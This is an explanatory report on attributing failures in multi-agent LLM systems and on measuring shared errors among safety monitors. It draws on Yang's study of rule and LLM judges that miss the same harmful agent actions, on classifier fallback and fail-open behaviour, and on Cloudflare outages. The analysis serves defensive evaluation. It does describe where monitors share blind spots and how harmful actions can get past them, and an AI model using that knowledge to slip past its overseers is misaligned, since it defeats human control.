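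The high scores in the last row come mostly from an easier test. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators injected errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so the cause is known for certain, as in the fault experiments described earlier. But injected errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. With the same model that DeFA used, reading the whole log at once found the right step in 17.9% of runs from Who&When and 69.7% from Who&When Pro. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another localisation method, also removed data from Who&When Pro that would have revealed where the errors were.

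Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step. A random guess is right 20% of the time among Magentic-One's five agents but 2% of the time among 50 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because agents act more than once, and that agent accuracy and step accuracy do not always improve together. Step accuracy is the better guide for a developer who needs to repair a particular instruction.

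Some tests also give the localisation method the correct answer to the original question. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people investigating real failures often don't have this answer. Xia and colleagues' results do not depend on it.

Xia and colleagues found that several localisation methods most often misattributed failures to a verification agent in the generated teams and to the web-browsing agent in Magentic-One. They suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible in these agents' work. These agents also cause many failures themselves, so a localisation method cannot simply exclude them.

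A correct label can still omit a pivotal component. If a generator makes a mistake and a monitor approves it, the dataset's rule assigns the label to the generator because its error came first. The monitor was also pivotal, so an operator who repairs only the generator leaves the monitor's weakness in place.

The rule also becomes unclear when a run contains two separate errors. Suppose a planner misreads a date at step 3, a programmer makes an arithmetic mistake at step 9, and either error alone would spoil the answer. Zhang and colleagues correct the chosen step and make the later actions correct too, so under their definition the planner is responsible. Xia and colleagues correct one step and let the agents continue as before. If the programmer makes the same mistake again, no single correction saves the run, and under their definition the failure has no decisive step.

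### When two monitors both refuse

Both definitions are versions of the "but-for" test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that event. Applied to a component, the test determines whether it was pivotal for one past output.

The test fails when an outcome has more causes than necessary. Suppose every reply needs approval from the classifier C and a second monitor D, and both refuse the same reply. The delivery rule gives C × D = 0 × 0 = 0. If only C had approved, the result would have been 1 × 0 = 0, and if only D had approved, 0 × 1 = 0. Neither refusal therefore counts as a cause under the test, even though the monitors blocked the reply.

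Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by letting an investigator change other facts before applying it. Here, the investigator first supposes that D approved. The reply is still blocked, because C refuses and 0 × 1 = 0. If C had also approved, the product would be 1 × 1 = 1 and the reply would go through, so C's refusal counts as a cause. D's refusal is a cause for the same reason.

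The definition limits what an investigator may suppose, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. Roughly, a supposed change must not alter the outcome if the proposed cause stays the same. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the investigator may only hold other facts at their actual values. The two refusals together are then the cause, and each is part of it.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before an event makes the difference, its degree of responsibility is

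1 / (k + 1).

For C's refusal, k is 1, because only D's verdict has to change. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for both C and D. If C alone had refused, k would be 0 and C's responsibility would be 1. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election between two candidates. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1. If it is 11 to 0, each has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to change sides before one vote could decide the result.

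The same count works for any approval rule. If blocking an output takes m refusals and r monitors refuse, each refusal has a responsibility of 1/(r − m + 1). For three monitors this gives:

| Approval rule | One refuses | Two refuse | Three refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two of three | delivered | 1 | 1/2 |
| One approval suffices | delivered | delivered | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are unsuitable for dividing revenue or damages without a further rule. If three monitors must all approve an output and they all wrongly approve a harmful one, each approval has a responsibility of 1, because any one refusal would have stopped the output. Adding more monitors with a veto does not reduce the responsibility of the existing ones.

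The order in which monitors run can also matter. To save money, a system may run D only if C approves. If C refuses a reply that D would also have refused, D never runs. Under the but-for test, C again made no difference, because D would have blocked the reply. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that D did not refuse, which makes C's refusal the cause. This matches the log, which records C's refusal but not that D would have refused too. An operator who relaxed C to reduce false blocks would unexpectedly find D blocking the same replies. Running every monitor on a sample of refused outputs would reveal the overlap.

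If D ran but its verdict is missing from the log, the investigator can average C's responsibility over D's possible verdicts. With a 60% chance that D refused, C's expected responsibility is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for this kind of average over the situations someone considers possible.

All these calculations require the delivery rule as well as the verdicts. If an investigator believes that all three monitors must approve when two approvals are enough, the formula gives each of two refusing monitors half the responsibility it should have.

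### A monitor that has never refused

The main limitation of every method based on logs is that it cannot identify the role of a component whose state has never changed. Suppose a component C has approved a million replies and the system delivered all of them. The log doesn't show whether C has a veto, because it would look the same if C could stop any reply, if the software ignored C's verdicts, or if C could no longer do anything except approve.

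More data of the same kind would not show what happens when C refuses. By the rule used earlier for failed runs, 10,000 approvals without a refusal show only that C probably refuses fewer than 0.03% of such outputs. The correlation between C's verdicts and deliveries is also undefined, because neither varies.

SLIC and failure localisation miss such a monitor just as BOHM does. SLIC gives credit for content, and a monitor that only approves adds no content. Failure localisation might flag C for approving a bad answer, but it does not show whether a refusal would have taken effect. An investigator who ranked components by any of these methods could put C last, even though C might be the only component that can stop the whole system.

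Logs can still show that C lacks a veto. An operator can compare the delivery log with C's verdicts and look for outputs that the system delivered after C refused them, or without any verdict from C. If the system delivered a refused output, C's refusal does not always block delivery. A delivered output with no verdict shows that outputs can bypass C, perhaps because the software fails open or reused a stored reply.

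Finding no delivery without a matching approval is weaker evidence than finding one. If a million recorded deliveries all have a matching approval, the rate of unchecked deliveries among those that get logged is probably below three in a million. But an email that an agent sends through its own tool may never appear in the delivery log. A log with many refusals by C can also mislead if D refused the same outputs, because they would have been blocked without C. The most useful entry is one in which C refuses, every other monitor approves and the output is not delivered. If no such entry exists, the operator can create one with a forced-block test.

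## Measurements of errors that components share

Each model of shared causes described earlier needs a number for how much the components' errors overlap, such as β in the beta-factor model or ρ in the copula. Researchers get this number by giving several components the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. The first large test of this kind, in the 1980s, used ordinary programs. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models this way and, more recently, the monitors that check agents' actions.

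### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee modeled N-version programming, which takes a vote among separately written versions of a program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

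Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

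Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Version 22 failed ten times as often as version 20, but it would have been a much better backup for version 8 because it failed on only 36 of the 323 inputs.

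About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

Voting still removed about 94% of the failures. A vote of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

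Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had not followed a rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of their versions had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. An auditor who compared the source code for matching mistakes would have missed these joint failures. They added that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They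 also said the UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that it left less room for diversity.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA-led experiment that tested 20 program versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The team included one of Knight and Leveson's critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the versions did not fail independently, as in their own experiment. Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied.

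Writing a program several times is expensive, so N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, or several models make the same mistakes, the versions' failures will again be correlated.

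### When two models are both wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used the published answers from two leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
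|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A regression then estimated which pairs of models share more errors. On Helm, the estimate was that two models of average accuracy from different developers chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7, and a shared base architecture added 8.

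Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make look more alike. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones will usually reduce joint errors, but the second model will usually add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

Measuring how often two components give the same answer when both are wrong suits questions with several wrong answers. It is useless for monitors that only approve or refuse, because two wrong verdicts on the same output are always identical, so every pair would score 100%. The measure also leaves out how often both components err, which operators need to know. For monitors, this is the joint miss rate.

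Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues had one model at a time grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. An ablation can have the same bias if a model grades the results.

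### Votes and averages

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't give the figure expected by chance, which would depend on how many models got each question wrong. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

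The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but a vote cannot identify which model is right.

Manrique and colleagues found that majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so an operator who did not know in advance which model was best would have gained by voting, although the paper concludes that voting does not help. Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones concerned a document that the models had not received or a court ruling issued after their training. Changing the models would not fix such errors, but a retriever that supplied the missing text might.

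Numerical estimates allow a finer test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A Fermi question asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how many grains of rice would fill a bathtub. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models and measured the errors in orders of magnitude. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average.

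The deviations were independent. Between two answers from the same team of identical models, they had a correlation of between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging many answers removes these deviations but leaves the model's average error on the question, which accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model. If ρ is that share, a team of N answers is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. For 30 answers and ρ = 0.906 this gives 30/27.3, or about 1.1. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single answer by only 1.7% in the median case, while answers with no average error on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%.

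In Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, components err independently on any one question, but their errors are correlated across questions because some questions are harder than others. A researcher who asked one question many times would find independent errors and could wrongly conclude that more answers would help, so the test has to cover many different questions.

Different models also made similar errors. The errors in two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, at which thirty answers would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams built from only one of those models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. Three rounds of debate reduced the agents' disagreement by 93% but left their shared error almost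 unchanged, so agreement after a debate is weak evidence that the answer is right. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

Larger commercial models shared errors in a forecasting test. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief about the events.

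### Rules and model judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about safety monitors. In the study, five monitors each judged the same 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. The labels specified that a monitor should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and only warn about 180. One monitor was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns. The other four were language models: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each monitor could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

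These figures count a request for review as a catch. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, they would have about six in common (1.1% of the actions), but they had 29 in common (5.2%). In the beta-factor model, this overlap corresponds to a β of about 0.46, so nearly half of each judge's misses would come from a shared cause.

The rule layer missed more harmful actions by itself, 13.4%, but its misses overlapped far less with those of the judges. If their errors were independent, the rule layer and Opus would both miss 1.4% of the harmful actions, and they missed the same seven, or 1.3%.

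Adding Sonnet as a third judge helped little, since it caught only three of the 29 harmful actions that Haiku and Opus had both missed. Sonnet missed 17% of the harmful actions overall, so if the three judges' errors had been independent, about one action would have got past all three, rather than 26.

### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g of the harmful actions, all of them would miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to P and solving for n gives

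n = ln P / ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, P is 29/560 and g is 59/560, because both judges have that miss rate. This makes n equal to −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32, so the two judges together protect as well as 1.32 independent judges of the same quality. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06. It is slightly above 2 because the pair had seven joint misses, and about eight would be expected if their misses were independent.

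| Pair | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Complete overlap gives n = 1 only if the monitors have equal miss rates. Suppose one monitor misses 10% and another misses 40%, including everything the first misses. Then P is 0.1, g is √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2, and n is 1.43, although the second monitor adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible n beside each result. For the pairs in the table, it ranges from 1.00 to 1.41.

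A pair of monitors can also have a high n and still miss many harmful actions. Two independent monitors that each miss half of all harmful actions have an n of 2 and let a quarter of them through. Haiku and Opus have an n of only 1.32 but let through about 5%. An operator choosing between finished designs should compare joint miss rates, and use n to check whether a second monitor adds as much protection as its own accuracy would lead one to expect.

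A monitor's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. The extra rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed, and all four judges already blocked nearly all of the newly caught actions.

### Whether a request for review counts as a catch

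GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person for review, while the other monitors each sent between 2 and 17. It was the most accurate monitor if a review counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of the harmful actions. If only a block counts, it missed 9.8% and its accuracy was ordinary.

The choice also affects what GPT-5.5 appears to add to the other judges. This table compares two possible additions on the harmful actions that Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all missed.

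| | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three judges | 26 | 32 |
| Of these, GPT-5.5 catches | 21 | 13 |
| Of these, the rule layer catches | 22 | 28 |

A fourth judge looks about as useful as the rule layer under the first rule, but under the second, the rule layer catches more than twice as many of the remaining actions as the judge does.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed depending on whether reviews counted as catches. Counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. The conclusions include GPT-5.5's rank among the judges, its correlation with the others and the apparent benefit of a judge from a second developer. "Reversed" is too strong for some of them. The benefit of a second developer, for example, only fell by half.

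How to count an action sent to review depends on what happens next. If nobody reviews it and the software carries it out anyway, it is a miss. If the software holds it until a person decides, the person's error rate matters. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions they receive. GPT-5.5 let eight harmful actions through without a block or a review, and reviewers would let through about nine of the 47 it sent to them, so its effective miss rate would be about 3.1%. To support this calculation, a test should record reviews as a separate verdict from "caught" and "missed".

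### Buying the second monitor from another company

Using judges from different developers has only a small measured benefit in reducing shared mistakes. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions. With reviews counted as misses, its pairs with the other four judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, much like the pairs of Anthropic models. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 had the lowest value, 1.26. DeepSeek and the rule layer were equivalent to 1.83 layers.

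The other studies mostly had similar results. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the error correlations of same-family pairs from those of other pairs. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus's answers were more similar to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. That comparison is weaker evidence because it includes correct answers, on which strong models agree anyway. Kim and colleagues did find more shared errors between models from the same company, but on Helm the difference was only 2 points.

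A second supplier can keep a service running during the first supplier's outage, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect its model to make very different mistakes. Switching from a language model to fixed rules made a much larger difference in Yang's test.

### How far the result for rules holds

Yang's data show no clear overlap between the errors of the rule layer and those of the judges, but they cannot rule out a considerable one, so they do not establish that the two err independently. The seven joint misses of the rule layer and Opus are compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

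Yang also ran a formal test of independence with limits fixed in advance. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one monitor misses an action when the other misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. Independent monitors have a ratio of 1, and a pair passed only if there was evidence that its true ratio lay between ½ and 2. None of the four pairs passed, and the plausible range for one ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four passed under a second, looser limit, but so did a pair of judges that clearly shared errors, so Yang rejected that limit as proof of independence.

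The rule layer's miss rate also depended on where the harmful actions came from. Of the 560 actions, 473 came from collections that its developers had used to tune or patch it, and it missed about 6% of those. It missed 52.9% of the other 87, which came from an area its rules did not cover. Even if its errors on actions of this second kind were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of those the judge missed.

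Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Anthropic judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, and every monitor missed most of them. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer's pairs with the judges scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. The pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rule layer therefore still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but it was far less independent of them than in the main test.

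Nobody yet knows why the judges' errors overlap. Some actions may be hard for any monitor, as in the difficulty model, or the judges may share a weakness that different training would remove. Yang estimated how much of the excess overlap came from difficulty by scoring each action according to how many of the other monitors missed it. The estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which monitors did the scoring and how reviews were counted. The rest is unexplained, and Yang warns against treating it as proof of a shared weakness.

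All the actions came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the monitors' verdicts. A determined attacker would look for actions that every monitor misses, so a low joint miss rate on a fixed collection cannot show how well the same monitors would work against such an attacker.

### What to measure before crediting redundancy

An operator who wants to claim that a second monitor adds safety needs to know how often both monitors miss the same cases. This cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates, so both monitors should judge the same labelled set, and the operator should keep both verdicts for every case rather than only each monitor's totals.

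Measuring the errors that three monitors share requires counting the cases that all three miss, because the counts for pairs do not determine that number. If each of the three pairs has ten joint misses, all three monitors could miss the same ten cases, or there may be no case that all three miss.

The set also needs acceptable outputs, because monitors can share false blocks as well as misses. In Yang's main test, Haiku raised a false alarm on 18 of the 379 acceptable actions and Opus on 16. If an alarm from either judge were enough to veto an action, the pair would wrongly stop 18 actions if their errors overlapped completely and 34 if they did not overlap at all. If a block required alarms from both judges, the pair would wrongly stop 16 actions with complete overlap and none without overlap. Overlap therefore makes false blocks rarer under the first rule and more common under the second,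 so an operator needs to know how many false alarms the judges share before choosing between the rules.

Overlapping refusals also affect people who try another service after a rejection. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable, but applying to more firms helped applicants far less than it would have with unrelated rankings.

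The test should run on the monitors as deployed, with the same prompts and settings. Yang collected verdicts twice, under different conditions, from what the records describe as the same version of Sonnet. It raised false alarms on 6 acceptable actions the first time in one collection and 76 in the other. The model that answers may also differ from the one requested. Yang requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the change was a field naming the model. The pattern of overlap was more stable. In a repeat with fixed versions, Sonnet missed 21 harmful actions, whereas a newer version had missed 95. Pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers when reviews were counted as misses.

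The number of harmful cases limits how low a joint miss rate the test can support. An operator would need about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses to support the 0.1% rate calculated earlier for three independent monitors, by the same rule used for failed runs. With 560 cases and no joint misses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would still be about 0.5%. Each kind of case the monitors must handle needs its own count, because a large number of familiar cases can hide a high joint miss rate on a few unfamiliar ones.

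## Deployed systems: documentation and outages

Outsiders can rarely remove a component from a commercial product or read its logs, but they can read what the provider publishes. Some companies publish a postmortem after an outage, explaining which component stopped the service and how. Developer documentation describes what happens when a safety classifier flags a request. These documents cover live products, unlike most of the experiments above, but the provider chooses what to include.

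### The bot classifier that stopped Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Every request passes through its core proxy, which runs a series of security modules. One of them, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from an automated program. Customers can write rules that block requests with a suspicious score. The model only supplies the score, so a diagram of this design would show the model without a veto.

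On 18 November 2025, a fault in this module stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a postmortem the same day with this sequence of events, in UTC:

- 11:05: Engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the classifier's configuration file then began to return duplicate rows.
- 11:20 or 11:28: Visitors began to see error pages. The postmortem's text gives the earlier time and its timeline gives the later one.
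- 13:05: Engineers moved two dependent services, a data store and a login service called Access, to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage.
- 14:24: They stopped the production and distribution of new configuration files.
- 14:30: They distributed a correct file, and most traffic recovered.
- 17:06: All services were working normally again.

The configuration file lists the model's features, the traits of a request that the model uses to calculate the score. The model normally used about 60 features. The module reserved memory for them in advance, so it had a fixed limit of 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit. The code did not handle the resulting error, so the newer version of the proxy returned an error page for any traffic that depended on the module.

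Cloudflare has data centers in hundreds of cities, but this redundancy didn't help because the same file went to all of them. The fault was also hard to diagnose because the system built a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced bad ones. The network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. The module would have passed a test run while the files were good.

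### One fault, two proxies

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. The same file reached both, with different results:

| Customer's setup | Effect of the faulty file |
|---|---|
| FL2, with traffic that depends on the bot module | error pages |
| FL, with rules that block bots | many legitimate requests blocked |
| FL, with no rules that use the bot score | none |

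In FL2, the module's failure had the same effect as a refusal. This made the classifier a veto component, but only because of how the proxy handled the failure. The classifier had not classified any of the blocked requests as suspicious.

FL kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. If the default had been a score typical of human visitors, the same rules would have let every bot in. The choice of default score therefore determines whether the system fails open or closed, even if the programmer thinks of it only as a placeholder.

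Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places where better handling would probably have spared nearly all customers. The module could have fallen back on safe default values when it could not read the file, or the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that the module now rejects an unreadable file and keeps using the previous one, which the company calls "fail stale". If the previous file is also unavailable, the module fails open. New configurations also reach a small share of traffic first, so a bad file should no longer reach every data center at once.

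Failing open would be wrong for some of Cloudflare's other products. During the November outage, Access showed an error page to people it could not authenticate and let none of them reach the application they wanted, which is the right behavior for a login service. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its data sources and detected spam less accurately, but mail kept arriving. The company now chooses for each product whether reduced service is better than none.

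### A test tool with an accidental veto

Less than three weeks later, the old proxy failed but the new one did not. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were increasing the amount of data its firewall could inspect when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the change. The engineers turned the tool off because it had no effect on customers' traffic.

The old proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but looked for their results and crashed when there were none. Websites that used both the old proxy and a standard set of firewall rules returned errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC on 5 December.

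The old proxy could not serve requests without the test tool, even though a diagram of the firewall would show the tool as a null component because its verdicts never affected a request. Running the one-removal test once on a copy of the system would have revealed this. Cloudflare had used its emergency switch to disable rules many times, but never on a rule of this type, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years.

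Each proxy survived the fault that stopped the other, so neither was safer in general. This helped in November, when engineers could move two services from the new proxy to the old one. Most customers' traffic ran on only one proxy, so it had no backup.

Cloudflare can also be a veto component in other companies' AI products. TechInformed reports that during the December outage, Anthropic's status page listed its chat service, Claude.ai, as unavailable. A diagram of Claude's language models and safety classifiers would not have included Cloudflare, the component that kept users out.

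### Getting around a failed component

The November outage also blocked some of the ways around it. Customers change their Cloudflare settings in a control panel whose login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile failed along with the proxy, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare's own security systems similarly delayed its engineers. The company has since set up backup access to 18 internal services, and in April 2026 it rehearsed using this access with more than 200 employees.

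An override is useful in an emergency only if it does not depend on the component it is meant to override. For example, if the two people who can overrule a safety monitor must first pass a check that runs on the same servers as the monitor, a server crash could leave them unable to act.

Customers who routed their traffic around Cloudflare got their websites back but lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A workaround that nobody removes leaves an unchecked path, like the forgotten test address described earlier, so a component can remain without its veto long after it has recovered from an outage.

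### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's router fault of August 2025 lowered the quality of answers without blocking any. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had failed the previous day. According to VentureBeat, the router assigned each prompt to one of four versions of GPT-5, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that a router chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model, and that 70% of prompts are easy. Both models answer 95% of the easy prompts acceptably. On the other 30%, the reasoning model succeeds 85% of the time and the fast model 45%. If the router sends every hard prompt to the reasoning model, 92% of all answers are acceptable. If the router breaks and sends every prompt to the fast model, the share falls to 80%.

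Every prompt gets a reply in both cases, so an operator who tracked only deliveries would see no change. The router's importance, measured as the difference it makes, is zero for delivery and 12 percentage points for quality. If it instead failed by sending everything to the reasoning model, quality would stay at 92%, but replies would be slower and more expensive.

The size of the real effect is unknown. Altman did not explain what had caused the fault, how many requests it affected or which models answered them. He promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day, but OpenAI was also changing how the router chose between models, so any improvement would reflect both the repair and the new settings. Users' complaints do not isolate the effect either, because they had several causes. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes opposition to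 the router itself, and subscribers also wanted to keep the older GPT-4o model.

Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually. These changes help users notice a routing fault and work around it, so the router remains pivotal mainly for people who let it choose.

### Block, redirect or record

According to providers' documentation, a system can block a flagged request, send it to another model or only record the result. The table lists the defaults for the Claude apps and for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for businesses that use OpenAI's models. The Claude defaults come from Anthropic's help pages, and the Azure OpenAI defaults come from Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

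| Classifier | Response to a flagged request |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 and 5.5, cybersecurity | sends it to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5, biology | sends it to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5, development of advanced language models | sends it to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 and 5.5, distillation | blocks it |
| Azure OpenAI, prompts | returns an error |
| Azure OpenAI, replies | withholds the reply or cuts it off |

According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and 5.1 also redirect biology requests to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Azure customers can make a filter record its findings without blocking, which removes its veto. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* says the service can still report a category and severity for filters that no longer block anything.

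A classifier's power can also differ between customers. Anthropic runs verification programs that give approved security and life sciences organizations access with fewer restrictions, so a request that the classifier blocks for one customer may go through for another.

What happens to a refused request also depends on the platform. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can retry the request on another Claude model. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, this works only through Anthropic's own interface, and Inspect ignores the setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The same classifier would therefore redirect a request on one platform and block it on another, so tests on the two platforms could give different success rates for the same model.

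### A backup for refusals but not for outages

Developers who use Anthropic's API can turn on automatic server-side fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a classifier's refusal triggers it. If the requested model is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer receives that error and the fallback model never gets the request.

Let A be the requested model, C its classifier and B the fallback model, for a category of request that has a fallback. The delivery rule for a new conversation is

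A × max(C, B).

Switching off A gives 0 even when B is working, so A is a veto component despite having a substitute. C is not a veto component, because B can answer when C refuses. C and B together form a blocking set, because the refusal stands if C flags a request while B is overloaded. A classifier that normally redirects requests can therefore start blocking them when traffic is heavy, so Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model.

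Once a conversation has fallen back, the API tries for about an hour to send later messages straight to B without running A. The records of those messages contain no refusal, even though B answers them because of an earlier one. An investigator who looked at only one of these messages would not find the classifier that determined which model wrote the reply.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss refusals. Anthropic's API returns a refusal with HTTP status code 200, which means success. If a bad update made a classifier refuse everything, a customer who tracked only error codes would see no problem. Azure OpenAI returns error code 400 for a blocked prompt, but it returns a filtered reply with code 200 and a separate field that gives the reason.

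### When the filter does not run

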